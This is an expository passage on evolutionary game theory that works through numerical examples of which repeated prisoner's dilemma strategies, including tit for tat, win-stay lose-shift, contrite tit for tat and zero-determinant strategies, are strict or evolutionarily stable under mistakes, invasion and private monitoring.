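If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects once and then returns to tit for tat, it earns T, S, T, S and so on, like the alternating mutant that Axelrod and Hamilton considered. The first defection therefore does not pay if

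R + δR > T + δS, or δ > (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

Suppose the partner has just defected by mistake. Tit for tat prescribes retaliation, after which the player's payoffs alternate T, S, T, S. A player who forgives the mistake gets R in every round. Retaliation is better only if T + δS > R + δR, which requires δ to be below 1/3. At δ = 0.9, forgiving earns 20 and retaliating earns 11.1. At δ = 1/3 the two choices tie, so tit for tat is not strict there either.

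A tit-for-tat partner responds only to the player's last action. If the player has just cooperated, the partner will cooperate next, whether it has just cooperated or defected. Each of the player's options therefore has the same consequences in both cases, so at most one action can be the only best reply. Tit for tat prescribes cooperation in the first case and defection in the second, so it cannot be strict in both.

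### Win-stay lose-shift

Two win-stay lose-shift players defect only after a round in which their actions differed. If one defects by mistake, both therefore defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, as Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak explain in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (2007).

When the strategy prescribes cooperation, a player who defects gets T and then P, while a player who follows the strategy gets R twice. From the third round onwards both earn the same. The prescribed action is strictly better if

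R + δR > T + δP, or δ > (T − R)/(R − P) = 1/2.

When the strategy prescribes mutual defection, a player who cooperates gets S and causes another round of punishment. Defecting is strictly better if P + δR > S + δP, which holds in every prisoner's dilemma. At δ = 0.9, defecting when the strategy prescribes cooperation lowers a player's discounted payoff by 0.8, and cooperating when it prescribes defection lowers it by 2.8.

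Unconditional cooperators cannot drift into a population of win-stay lose-shift players as they can into one of tit for tat players. A win-stay lose-shift player that defects against a cooperator by mistake earns T, so it keeps defecting against that cooperator.

With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), however, the single round of punishment is too mild to deter defection. The threshold (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) equals 1, so win-stay lose-shift fails at every δ below 1. A defector gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 points one round later, when they are worth less.

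In a donation game the threshold is c/(b − c), which is below 1 only if the benefit b is more than twice the cost c. Imhof and colleagues found the same ratio in a study of large populations, where the strategies always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift compete in endless games with rare mistakes and rare mutations. Win-stay lose-shift prevails if b/c is above 2, and always defect if it is below 2. Tit for tat never prevails, but it helps win-stay lose-shift by quickly invading populations of defectors. Without tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift needs a ratio of at least 3.

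### Contrite tit for tat

Another remedy for tit for tat is to distinguish justified from unjustified defections. In 1986, Robert Sugden proposed a strategy that does this, now known as contrite tit for tat. A modified tit for tat was also one of the two stable strategies in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*. Boerlijst and colleagues describe contrite tit for tat in terms of standing. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing, and defecting puts it in bad standing unless it was in good standing and its partner was not. A contrite player defects only when its own standing is good and its partner's is bad.

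Suppose one of two contrite players defects by mistake and falls into bad standing. In the next round it cooperates while its partner defects, and the partner keeps its good standing because the defection was justified. Both are then in good standing and return to cooperation. With δ = 0.9, the test gives:

| Situation | Prescribed action | Total from following it | Total from the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
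| Both have the same standing | cooperate | 20 | 18.3 |
| Only the partner is in bad standing | defect | 21 | 20 |
| Only the player is in bad standing | cooperate | 17 | 15.3 |

In the first situation, a player who defects without justification earns T, then S while making amends. Cooperating in both rounds is better if R + δR > T + δS, which means δ > (T − R)/(R − S), the same threshold as in the first comparison for tit for tat.

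In the second situation, tit for tat failed because the partner would respond to retaliation by defecting again. A contrite partner accepts the retaliation, so the player gains T − R = 1 by retaliating.

In the third situation, a player who refuses to make amends gets P instead of S, but remains in bad standing and has to make amends a round later. Making amends is strictly better if S + δR > P + δS, which gives δ > (P − S)/(R − S). Both thresholds are 1/3 in the running example. All of this assumes the players agree on each other's standing, but they may not if they see different histories.

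The five strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Information needed | Condition for strictness in every state | With b = 3, c = 1 | With Axelrod's payoffs | Smallest loss from deviating, with b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | none | P > S | every δ | every δ | 1 |
| Grim trigger, counting own defections | whether both cooperated in the last round | δ > (T − R)/(T − P) | δ > 1/3 | δ > 1/2 | 1 |
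| Tit for tat | partner's last action | impossible | never | never | none: forgiving gains 8.9 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | whether the last actions matched | δ > (T − R)/(R − P) | δ > 1/2 | never | 0.8 |
| Contrite tit for tat | both players' standing | δ > (T − R)/(R − S) and δ > (P − S)/(R − S) | δ > 1/3 | δ > 2/3 | 1 |

### Other strategies based on standing

A strategy called Remorse can be strict in every state when win-stay lose-shift is not. It cooperates if it is in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the previous round. Boerlijst and colleagues find that its critical condition is T + δP > R + δR, the reverse of the condition for win-stay lose-shift. With Axelrod's payoffs, Remorse is strict in every state for any δ between 1/2 and 1. It fails in the running example at δ = 0.9, because a player does better by forgiving a mistake than by punishing it.

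A strategy can pass the test and still give its players low payoffs. The strategy Weakling, for example, cooperates only when it is in bad standing. Two Weakling players alternate between defecting together, which puts both in bad standing, and cooperating together, which restores their good standing. They earn about half of what full cooperators earn. Yet in the running example at δ = 0.9, every one-step deviation from Weakling lowers the deviator's payoff, although the smallest loss is only 0.1.

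Boerlijst and colleagues also simulated populations in which players could use any rule based on the last round's actions and standings, with randomness allowed. They started 100 runs from always defect at each of two values of T, keeping R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

| Where the population settled | T = 5.5 | T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit for tat or similar strategies | 79 runs | 71 runs |
| Remorse or similar strategies | 21 runs | 0 |
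| Win-stay lose-shift or similar strategies | 0 | 20 runs |
| Weakling or similar strategies | 0 | 9 runs |

No simulation run stayed with always defect, even though it passes the test. The simulations averaged payoffs over infinitely long games, so a mutant lost little or nothing by trying to cooperate with a defector for a few rounds. Each mutant strategy also entered at 0.11 per cent of the population, so mutants gained a little from meeting each other. Boerlijst and colleagues attribute the frequent success of contrite tit for tat to the large number of nearly equivalent strategies around it.

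Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, accept that mistakes make many fairly simple strategies evolutionarily stable, but doubt that the repeated prisoner's dilemma describes typical interactions in nature. They cite experiments in which both rats in a pair cooperated in almost half of the rounds, but the order of the rats' choices matched neither tit for tat nor the strategies theorists have proposed as ESSs, such as win-stay lose-shift.

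### Three rules with a memory of one round

Without standings, the options are much more limited. In *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, Jeffrey Lorberbaum and colleagues assume that everyone's probability of cooperating must stay between some small number e and 1 − e. If e is small enough, the only ESSs with a memory of one round are always defect, win-stay lose-shift (which the paper calls Pavlov) and Grudge, the version of grim trigger tested above.

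Few of the 16 deterministic rules with this memory can pass the one-step test, because play after the coming round depends only on the actions taken in that round. A player's best action therefore depends only on what the partner is about to do.

Suppose a strict rule tells one player to cooperate and the other to defect after a round in which they acted differently. Defection must then be the only best reply to cooperation, and cooperation the only best reply to defection. But after a round in which both acted alike, the rule tells both to take the same action, which must therefore be the best reply to itself. This is a contradiction, so a strict rule must tell both players to do the same thing after every round. This excludes eight rules, including tit for tat.

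Seven of the remaining eight rules prescribe cooperation after at least one outcome. Such a rule can be strict only if defecting against a cooperator leads to a worse future than mutual cooperation does. Always cooperate fails because the future is the same either way. Four other rules fail for the same reason or because the future is better after a defection. That leaves Grudge and win-stay lose-shift, along with always defect. Contrite tit for tat is not on the list because it is not always possible to tell from the last round's actions whether a defection was justified.

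The student draft *n-Move Memory Evolutionarily Stable Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Clemens, 2013) adds payoff conditions for these results. Win-stay lose-shift requires 2R > T + P, the limit of its condition above as δ approaches 1. Grudge requires R + 2S < 3P, although the one-step test sets no such condition. The difference comes from averaging payoffs over an endless game. If a player always cooperates with Grudge, a mistake by either player ends their cooperation, but only a mistake by Grudge restores it. The player therefore earns R about a third of the time and S the rest of the time. In the running example, this averages 0, the same as two Grudge players earn. The averages also tie with Axelrod's payoffs. At δ = 0.9 and with very rare mistakes, the game will almost certainly end before Grudge makes the mistake that restores cooperation, so continuing to cooperate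 after cooperation has ended loses 1 point per round.

Clemens also extends win-stay lose-shift to a memory of n rounds. After a lone defection, both players defect for n rounds before they cooperate again. Clemens concludes that this strategy is an ESS if n is greater than (T − R)/(R − P). With Axelrod's payoffs, a memory of two rounds is enough.

The one-step test gives a corresponding condition for δ below 1:

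T − R < (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

With n = 2, the threshold is about 0.62 for Axelrod's payoffs and 0.37 for the running example. In comments attached to the draft, David Housman asks for a more complete proof of Clemens's result and argues that a step in Lorberbaum's proof is wrong. The one-step arguments here do not depend on that step.

### Strategies that fix the partner's payoff

Strategies that randomise can give a player unusual control over the partner's payoff. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson drew attention to "zero-determinant" strategies, which have a memory of one round. They include the equalizers that Boerlijst and colleagues described in 1997, which fix the partner's average payoff in an endless game.

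The formula of Boerlijst and colleagues gives the following example for the running example's payoffs:

| Outcome of the last round | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner defected | 0 |
| Only the player defected | 1 |
| Both defected | 1/2 |

Every partner averages a payoff of 1 per round against this strategy. If the partner always defects, the strategy cooperates in one third of the rounds, so the partner averages 3 × 1/3 = 1. If the partner always cooperates, the strategy cooperates in two thirds of the rounds, so the partner averages 2 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 1.

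Such a strategy cannot be strict, because every deviation from it earns the same payoff. This indifference can be useful when players receive private signals, but here it means that the strategy must meet condition 2 of the ESS definition. If win-stay lose-shift enters a population that uses the strategy in the table, residents and mutants both earn 1 against a resident. Against a mutant, residents still earn 1 but other mutants earn nearly 2, so the mutants spread.

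Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, make the same argument with Axelrod's payoffs. They study a payoff-fixing strategy, which holds every partner to an average of 2. It earns about 2.45 against win-stay lose-shift, so it outscores it in every match. But win-stay lose-shift earns 3 against itself, and in their calculations it drives the payoff-fixing strategy to extinction from every starting mixture they tried. Always defect can also replace the payoff-fixing strategy, which earns only 0.75 against a defector, while two defectors earn 1 each.

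Other zero-determinant strategies are extortionate: they secure a gain above P that is a fixed multiple of the partner's. If the multiple is 3, the partner can earn at most 1.91 with Axelrod's payoffs, and the extortioner then earns 3.73. Press and Dyson concluded that an extortioner would dominate any opponent that adapts to raise its own payoff. Adami and Hintze point out that extortioners eventually meet each other. They never cooperate after mutual defection, so they earn only 1 each. A more cooperative mutant can earn 1.91 in their population, so extortion isn't even a Nash equilibrium.

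This result can change if players of the payoff-fixing strategy recognise and cooperate with each other. They then earn 3 each, while a defector among them earns only 2, so they do better than always defect once they make up more than 20 per cent of the population. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because opponents can evolve to defeat the recognition.

### Equilibria that respond only to the partner

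A reactive strategy, such as tit for tat or generous tit for tat, responds only to the partner's previous action. In June 2026, Lesigang and colleagues characterised all symmetric Nash equilibria among reactive strategies in endless games without discounting. The result covers any finite number of actions, provided each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the partner's. The donation game meets this condition because helping lowers a player's payoff by a fixed amount and being helped raises it by a fixed amount.

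They classify each equilibrium by the set of actions that residents use with each other. In the running example, with only cooperation and defection, there are three classes:

| Actions that residents use | Chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated | Chance of cooperating after the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation only | 1 | at most 2/3 |
| Defection only | at most 1/3 | 0 |
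| Both | 1/3 higher than after a defection | any value that keeps both chances between 0 and 1 |

Tit for tat is in the first class, and always defect is in the second. The third class consists of equalizers. Earlier methods required calculating what a strategy earns against itself, which becomes difficult with many actions. Lesigang and colleagues replace that calculation with a list of linear equations and inequalities.

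None of these equilibria is strict. Lesigang and colleagues prove that any opponent that uses only the residents' own actions earns as much as the residents do, however it chooses among those actions. In the first class, every strategy that keeps cooperating with the residents ties with them, and in the third class, every strategy ties with them.

Their simulations suggest that equilibria with more of these ties are easier to invade. They added a third action to the donation game, a smaller favour at a lower cost, and exposed 100 random equilibria of each class to 100,000 random mutants. Mutants invaded equalizers most often. Equilibria in which residents used a single action were the most robust overall. In longer simulations, the smaller favour was the most common outcome when the benefit of full cooperation was low, and full cooperation replaced it as that benefit rose.

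Adding mistakes and a δ below 1 would not make the cooperative equilibria strict. A reactive partner's next action depends only on the player's last action, so the player's best choice cannot depend on what the partner did last. A reactive strategy responds only to the partner's last action, so it can be strict in every state only if it always prescribes the same action. Always cooperate fails because it does not punish defection, which leaves always defect as the only reactive strategy in the donation game that is strict in every state.

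## Does strictness protect against large invasions?

A strategy that is strict at every history can resist some share of mutants, but that share may be tiny, and for many strategies it shrinks towards zero as players become more patient. Always defect and grim trigger fail if we require this share to stay large however patient the players are, while win-stay lose-shift meets the requirement in the running example.

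### Barriers that shrink with patience

Always defect has the same invasion barrier against grim trigger as against tit for tat, 1/18 (5.6 per cent) at δ = 0.9. For other values of δ, a grim-trigger player still loses L = 1 against a defector, and against another grim-trigger player it earns G = 2/(1 − δ) − 3 more than a defector would. The barrier is therefore

L/(L + G) = (1 − δ)/(2δ).

The barrier is 0.5 per cent at δ = 0.99 and 0.05 per cent at δ = 0.999. Mutants lose 1 point against a defector however long the game lasts, but they gain more from playing each other with every extra round. Dal Bó and Pujals credit Roger Myerson with the proof that this barrier vanishes as δ approaches 1.

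Many inefficient strategies besides always defect are strict at every history. One such strategy cooperates in the first round, defects in the next nine, and repeats this cycle. If either player breaks the pattern, it defects for good. At δ = 0.9, residents earn 2/(1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 3.07, and a player who defects in the first round earns 3. A player therefore loses at least 0.07 points by defecting when the strategy prescribes cooperation, and at least 1 point by cooperating when it prescribes defection. The strategy is an ESS when mistakes are rare enough, although its players earn less than a sixth of the 20 points they could earn by always cooperating.

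The condition in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* admits all such strategies. According to Norman (2018), in *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable*, Yong-Gwan Kim proved in 1994 that limit ESSs rule out no more outcomes of the repeated prisoner's dilemma than subgame perfection does. If the players are patient, almost any average payoff between those of full defection and full cooperation remains possible.

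### Mutants that recognise each other

In their 1990 paper on infinitely rare mistakes, Fudenberg and Maskin also took patience to its limit and obtained a much sharper prediction. Their players care only about the average payoff over an endless game and use strategies with finitely many states. An inefficient strategy then loses to mutants that recognise each other by an unexpected action and cooperate from then on. Norman calls this a "secret handshake", a term from a 1990 paper by Arthur Robson.

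Bernergård outlines the proof, which looks at the history after which a resident earns least. The resident's partner sees the same past from the other side and may be doing better. The mutants can work as follows:

1. They copy the residents until mistakes produce this worst history, as will eventually happen.
2. A mutant in the worse-off position then takes the action that the resident strategy rules out. If its partner does nothing unusual in reply, the mutant goes back to the resident strategy. Since no history is worse than the one it started from, its long-run average cannot fall.
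3. A mutant in the partner's position watches for this signal. A resident would send it only by mistake, so the mutant replies with an unexpected action of its own, and both then cooperate.

The mutants earn as much against residents as residents do. They do better against each other than a resident would in their place, because together they reach the highest total payoff available to two players. The resident strategy can resist the mutants only if it gives even its worst-off player a share of that highest total. In the running example, mutual cooperation is worth 4 per round to the pair, a lone defection 2 and mutual defection 0. A surviving strategy must therefore return to mutual cooperation after every history, including after a mistake.

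In games where several divisions of payoffs reach the same highest total, the theorem guarantees each player only the smallest payoff in any of those divisions. Bernergård notes that Fudenberg and Maskin present their results as suggestive rather than definitive.

Maskin (2010), in *Culture, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, uses the same payoffs as the running example to show when an invasion depends on mistakes. If players are endlessly patient, conditional cooperators can displace always defect even if nobody makes mistakes. Maskin's alternating strategy, which defects forever once the pattern breaks, becomes vulnerable only when players sometimes misread an action. The misreading breaks the pattern for the mutants, who can then signal without losing any more payoff. Maskin speculates that immigration could help a society develop cooperation, because newcomers bring both new behaviour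 and misunderstandings. He offers no evidence but suggests looking for some.

The argument shows that mutants can displace an inefficient strategy, but not that they will last. Maskin's mutants cooperate unconditionally once they recognise each other, so a later mutant could send the signal and then defect. Fudenberg and Maskin prove separately that some efficient strategies are stable by their definition.

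### One barrier for every level of patience

Dal Bó and Pujals require more than resistance to a single mutant. In their definition, which uses the replicator dynamics, a strategy has a uniformly large basin of attraction if there is a fixed share K such that the population returns to the strategy whenever the other strategies together make up no more than K. The same K must work for every finite collection of other strategies, every δ close enough to 1 and every mistake rate close enough to 0. Unlike Fudenberg and Maskin, they place no limit on the complexity of strategies.

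Always defect fails this test because its barrier against grim trigger vanishes. Grim trigger also fails, because it turns into always defect after a mistake. Suppose a mutant plays grim trigger but starts afresh if both players defected in the first round. If both players defect by mistake in that round, two residents keep defecting, while two mutants return to cooperation. From then on, the payoffs are those of grim trigger against always defect, so the mutant again needs only 1/18 of the population at δ = 0.9. The probability that both players make this mistake doesn't change that threshold, because it affects L and G equally.

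Dal Bó and Pujals extend this to every unforgiving strategy, meaning one that has some history after which it defects for good whatever its partner does. They also show how a large basin limits the harshness of punishment. If a strategy can always withstand a share k of mutants, its players must earn more than

P + k(R − P)

per round after every history, in the limit of patient players and rare mistakes. In the running example, withstanding 10 per cent requires an average of more than 0.2 per round even after the worst history. The reason is again a signal: mutants that are not recognised can fall back on defection and earn at least P, while those that are recognised earn R.

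The conclusion is stronger for symmetric strategies, in which two players using the strategy always choose the same action as each other, even when their pasts differ. A symmetric strategy can have a uniformly large basin only if its average payoff returns to R after every history. Win-stay lose-shift is symmetric because both players defect after a lone defection. Contrite tit for tat is asymmetric because the offender cooperates while the victim retaliates. Dal Bó and Pujals have only partial results for asymmetric strategies.

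They prove that win-stay lose-shift has a uniformly large basin if 2R > T + P. In the running example, 4 is greater than 3. Two mutants show why patience doesn't erode its barrier:

- Always defect earns 3 in every other round against win-stay lose-shift, or 15.8 in total at δ = 0.9, where residents earn 20. The barrier is 1 − 1/(2δ).
- A more forgiving mutant skips one punishment. After a lone defection it cooperates immediately, then returns to win-stay lose-shift. It loses 2.8 against a resident, and against another mutant it gains only 0.8 more than a resident would. The barrier is (1 + 2δ)/(4δ).

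| Resident and mutant | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect against grim trigger | 5.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Grim trigger against its forgiving variant | 5.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Win-stay lose-shift against always defect | 44% | 49.5% | 49.95% |
| Win-stay lose-shift against its forgiving variant | 78% | 75% | 75% |

Forgiving mutants gain little here because residents resume cooperating after one round anyway. Against grim trigger, the same kind of mutant gains the value of all future cooperation.

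The condition fails with Axelrod's payoffs. Dal Bó and Pujals show that a longer punishment, like the one in Clemens's version of the strategy, makes it hold for any payoffs in which mutual cooperation yields more than taking turns to defect. Their proof for win-stay lose-shift requires mistakes to become rare faster than players become patient, with the chance of a mistake shrinking at least in proportion to (1 − δ)². The proof approximates payoffs by ignoring any further mistakes after a mutant first departs from the strategy. This limit keeps the resulting error small compared with what the mutant loses by departing.

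The requirement that one barrier hold at all high levels of patience is essential. Dal Bó and Pujals construct strategies that play win-stay lose-shift for a while, then defect for a much longer stretch, and repeat. At any given δ close enough to 1, with mistakes rare enough, these strategies can withstand a positive share of any mixture of mutants, even though their players seldom cooperate. That share falls to zero only as δ approaches 1.

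### Two mutants that succeed only together

Suppose residents play grim trigger, and exactly one player, the offender, defects by mistake in the first round. Residents then defect in every later round. Mutant A plays grim trigger, except that it cooperates in the second round when it is the victim of such a mistake. Mutant B instead makes this exception when it is the offender. After making its exception, either mutant keeps cooperating if its partner also cooperated in the second round, and otherwise defects in every later round.

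At δ = 0.9, an A player who is the victim earns the following from the second round onwards:

| | Offender plays grim trigger or A | Offender plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Victim plays grim trigger | 0 | 3 |
| Victim plays A | −1 | 20 |

Grim trigger can withstand any share of A or B alone. Two A players never make the exception at the same time, so without B players, A earns less than grim trigger whatever its share of the population. The same is true of B without A. But A earns more than grim trigger once B makes up over 1/18 of the population, and B earns more once A's share passes the same threshold. If each has a share of 6 per cent, both spread. At δ = 0.99, a share of just over 0.5 per cent each is enough.

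Dal Bó and Pujals prove that mutants entering together can invade at arbitrarily small shares, even when the resident strategy always cooperates with itself and defeats each mutant alone from any starting mix. Testing one mutant at a time would miss this, but testing two at a time is enough. If the gains that any two mutants can make from each other stay within a fixed multiple of the larger of their two losses against residents, a single barrier holds against any number of mutants together.

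They use such pairs of mutants to rule out some strategies that are not symmetric. A strategy does not have a uniformly large basin if, after some history, its average payoff stays below R by some fixed amount, whatever happens next. In their proof, one mutant departs from the strategy in one player's position and the other departs from it in the partner's.

### Stability without a population

Norman reaches a similar conclusion without relying on mutants meeting each other. He uses strategic stability, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed in 1986. A set of equilibria is stable only if, for every pattern of small mistakes in players' strategies, the disturbed game still has an equilibrium close to the set. Selten's older test requires this for only one pattern.

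Under permanent defection, an endlessly patient player can try cooperating, and give up if the partner doesn't respond, without lowering their average payoff. Under some patterns of mistakes, the partner has a small chance of responding in exactly the right way, which makes trying strictly better than defecting. So permanent defection isn't strategically stable, and neither is grim trigger, since the same experiment is also worthwhile after a mistake has ended cooperation. Norman's players must always be ready to abandon the experiment, because a partner may have sent an encouraging signal by accident, whereas Fudenberg and Maskin's mutants can commit permanently once they have recognised each other.

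By contrast, Norman finds a stable set among strategies that behave in the long run like win-stay lose-shift, which he calls "perfect tit-for-tat".

The result is weaker when players discount the future. Suppose a defector's partner has a chance β of responding to cooperation as a grim-trigger player would. At δ = 0.9, a player who cooperates in the first round and continues only if the partner also cooperates earns 20β − (1 − β), while one who always defects earns 3β. Cooperating first is better only if β is above 1/18, the same number as the invasion barrier, because mistakes now have the same effect on payoffs as mutants. For any fixed δ, cooperating first does worse than always defecting if mistakes are rare enough. Norman therefore shows only that, for any given size of disturbance, permanent defection is unstable if players are patient enough.

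### Finite populations

In a finite population, a mutant can get past the invasion barrier by chance, even if selection works against it at first. A single neutral mutant in a population of N takes over with probability 1/N. In 2004, Martin Nowak, Akira Sasaki, Christine Taylor and Drew Fudenberg showed that selection raises this probability above 1/N when the resident's invasion barrier is below one third, provided the population is large and payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction.

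This one-third rule comes from averaging over the whole course of an invasion. A mutant must pass through every low share of the population to reach a higher one, so what happens early affects its chances more. The influence of a share x is proportional to 1 − x, and the average share with this weighting is 1/3. Selection therefore favours the takeover if the mutant does better than the residents when it makes up a third of the population.

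At δ = 0.9, the barrier of always defect against tit for tat is 5.6 per cent, far below one third. A single tit-for-tat player earns less than the defectors around it, but selection still makes it more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. This holds for every δ above 0.6, or an average of more than 2.5 rounds. For this reason, the 2004 definition of an ESS in a finite population requires that a single mutant earn less than the residents and that its probability of taking over be below 1/N, the probability for a neutral mutant. Always defect meets the first requirement against tit for tat but not the second.

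Selection doesn't favour a takeover by either always defect or win-stay lose-shift when the two compete. Always defect can resist up to 56 per cent win-stay lose-shift players, and win-stay lose-shift can resist up to 44 per cent defectors. When mutations are rare, the population still switches occasionally between the two, and it spends more time with the strategy that has the larger barrier to invasion. In infinitely repeated games, both barriers are exactly one half when the benefit of cooperation is three times the cost, which explains the benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 that Imhof and colleagues found for win-stay lose-shift without tit for tat.

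Tit for tat lowers the required ratio to 2 because it displaces the defectors and then, when mistakes are rare, gives way to win-stay lose-shift. In an endless version of the running example, tit for tat averages 1 per round against itself and against win-stay lose-shift. Win-stay lose-shift also averages 1 against tit for tat, but almost 2 against itself. A strategy can therefore determine which of two strict equilibria becomes established without ever becoming established itself. The result also depends on which strategies a modeller allows. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* tries to base that choice on explicit principles, beginning with an unbiased set of strategies.

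### Laboratory experiments

Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette tested the importance of barriers with human subjects in an experiment published in 2011. Subjects played many repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, so they could learn from experience. The payoffs T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 stayed the same throughout, while R was 32, 40 or 48 and the continuation probability was 1/2 or 3/4. These six versions differ widely in the share of grim-trigger players needed for grim trigger to earn more than always defect:

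| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1/2 | impossible | 72% | 38% |
| δ = 3/4 | 81% | 27% | 16% |

Dal Bó and Pujals report from the experiment that subjects cooperate more often when grim trigger's basin against always defect is larger. If only strictness mattered, we might expect cooperation in five of the six versions, since defecting against grim trigger lowers a player's payoff in all but the first. A small required share matters because subjects don't start in a population that already cooperates, so they have to find out whether enough of the others are willing to.

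Subjects' strategies fit the theory less well. Dal Bó and Pujals acknowledge that experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette and by Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber have found little support for win-stay lose-shift. Simulated learners also tend to choose a harsher rule. In the model in Ioannou and Romero's *Learning with repeated-game strategies* (2014), players gradually favour strategies that have worked well for them, and grim trigger was the most common result in the prisoner's dilemma.

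One likely reason is that win-stay lose-shift does poorly while defectors are common, because it cooperates with a defector every other round, whereas grim trigger does so only once. With R = 40 and δ = 3/4, win-stay lose-shift must make up 91 per cent of the population to do better than always defect, compared with 27 per cent for grim trigger. With R = 48 and the same δ, the figures are 46 and 16 per cent. In the running example, win-stay lose-shift needs ten times the share that grim trigger does.

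The theorem about win-stay lose-shift concerns what happens once the strategy is common, so the strategy's rarity among inexperienced subjects doesn't contradict the theorem. Dal Bó and Pujals hope for experiments that start with win-stay lose-shift already widespread and test whether other strategies can displace it.

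## What if players see different histories?

If each player sees only a noisy private signal of what the other did, the players no longer share a history, and punishments that were strict best replies can stop being worth carrying out. Theorists restored cooperation by making each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but that indifference allows mutant strategies to invade. Cooperation can still be a strict equilibrium if the two players' signals are related in the right way.

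### Signals that only one player sees

Until now, a mistake changed an action and both players saw the result. Under private monitoring, each player knows its own actions and gets a private signal about its partner's, but doesn't know what signal the partner got. Heller's *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (2017) gives the example of a cartel in which each firm sees its own sales, an imperfect signal of whether a rival has secretly cut its prices. In the simplest version, the signal shows the partner's true action 99 per cent of the time and the opposite action otherwise, and the two players' errors are independent.

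Tit for tat does badly when players see different histories. *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Romero, 2011) shows that in an endless game, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of actions, however rare the observation errors are. Their average payoff is 1 per round, the same as when players sometimes take the wrong action.

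Contrite tit for tat no longer restores cooperation when players see different histories, because it relies on them agreeing about each other's standing. Suppose one player misreads its partner's cooperation as a defection. It retaliates and considers this justified. The partner sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn, also believing this is justified. They then take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would, until another error occurs.

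### Why a grim-trigger player stops punishing

Suppose everyone plays grim trigger and a player sees a defection in the first round. Every grim-trigger player cooperates in that round, so the signal must be wrong. The partner has almost certainly seen cooperation and will continue to cooperate. At δ = 0.9, with a 1 per cent error rate, defecting forever from now on earns about 3.0, while ignoring the signal and carrying on as before earns about 16.9.

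When players share a history, punishing is a strict best response because the partner is about to defect too, so cooperating loses a point. When they see different histories, a player who sees a bad signal has less reason to punish, because the partner doesn't know there is anything to punish. But if players ignore bad signals in the first round, a player gains by defecting in that round, so grim trigger is not an equilibrium.

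Win-stay lose-shift has the same problem. A player who misreads cooperation and switches to defection loses 0.8 at δ = 0.9, as much as one who defects for no reason, so ignoring the signal is better. Romero finds that win-stay lose-shift can still be an equilibrium in infinitely repeated games if players may use only machines with two states. Such a machine can't ignore the signals that are probably wrong while still reacting to the others.

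According to Heller, Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general version of the problem in 1991. If signals are independent and players ignore private information that doesn't affect their payoffs, constant defection is the only pure-strategy equilibrium.

Randomising at the start can make punishment worthwhile again. V. Bhaskar and Ichiro Obara (2002), extending work by Tadashi Sekiguchi, let each player choose at random between grim trigger and always defect. A bad signal may then mean that the partner chose always defect. Players will randomise only if they are indifferent between the two strategies, which at δ = 0.9 would require nearly everyone to defect. Bhaskar and Obara therefore split the game into several interleaved games. With ten games, the first consists of rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on, and the chance of reaching the next round of the same game is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Players are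 then indifferent when about 96 per cent choose grim trigger. After a bad signal in the first round, there is about a 79 per cent chance that the partner chose always defect, so punishing is the better choice. Everyone earns about 18.9.

### Making beliefs irrelevant

Michele Piccione (2002) and Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki (2002) found a way to avoid such calculations. Each player randomises so that the partner is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The partner then doesn't need to guess what the player has seen.

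For the running example, a simple version slightly adjusts the generous tit for tat that tied after every shared history. It cooperates in the first round and after every signal of cooperation, and after a signal of defection it cooperates with a probability of 62 per cent instead of 63. With 1 per cent errors, cooperating raises the chance that the partner sees cooperation from 1 to 99 per cent. This raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by 0.98 × 0.38 = 0.37, which at δ = 0.9 is worth 0.9 × 3 × 0.37 = 1, the cost of cooperating. This holds whatever the partner has seen before, so every strategy is a best reply. Residents earn 19.9, almost as much as they would without errors.

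Ely, Hörner and Olszewski generalized the idea in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2004). An equilibrium is belief-free if, after every private history, a player's plan for the rest of the game is optimal whatever the player believes about the other's history. They show that such equilibria support a large set of payoffs. In most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, though, this set excludes some payoffs that players could achieve with shared information, even when errors become very rare.

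The indifference condition oddly implies that people should retaliate less when their information improves. With 10 per cent errors instead of 1 per cent, players must forgive only 54 per cent of apparent defections, because a weaker link between actions and signals requires a stronger response. Heller cites a 2013 experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama in which subjects instead retaliated more severely when their signals were more accurate.

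### Mutants that defect whenever it costs nothing

If every strategy is a best reply to the residents, so is always defect. Constant defectors can therefore invade the simple strategy above, just as they could invade generous tit for tat. They earn more than the residents in any mix of defectors and residents, and spread until everyone earns 0.

Heller extends this to all belief-free equilibria except those he calls trivial, in which players play an equilibrium of the one-round game in every round whatever has happened before. Always defect is trivial in this sense. He proves three results for symmetric games, each assuming that every signal can occur after every pair of actions:

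| Games covered | What only a trivial belief-free equilibrium can be |
|---|---|
| All symmetric games | an ESS |
| Games without coincidental ties in payoffs, where signals carry some information about actions | neutrally stable |
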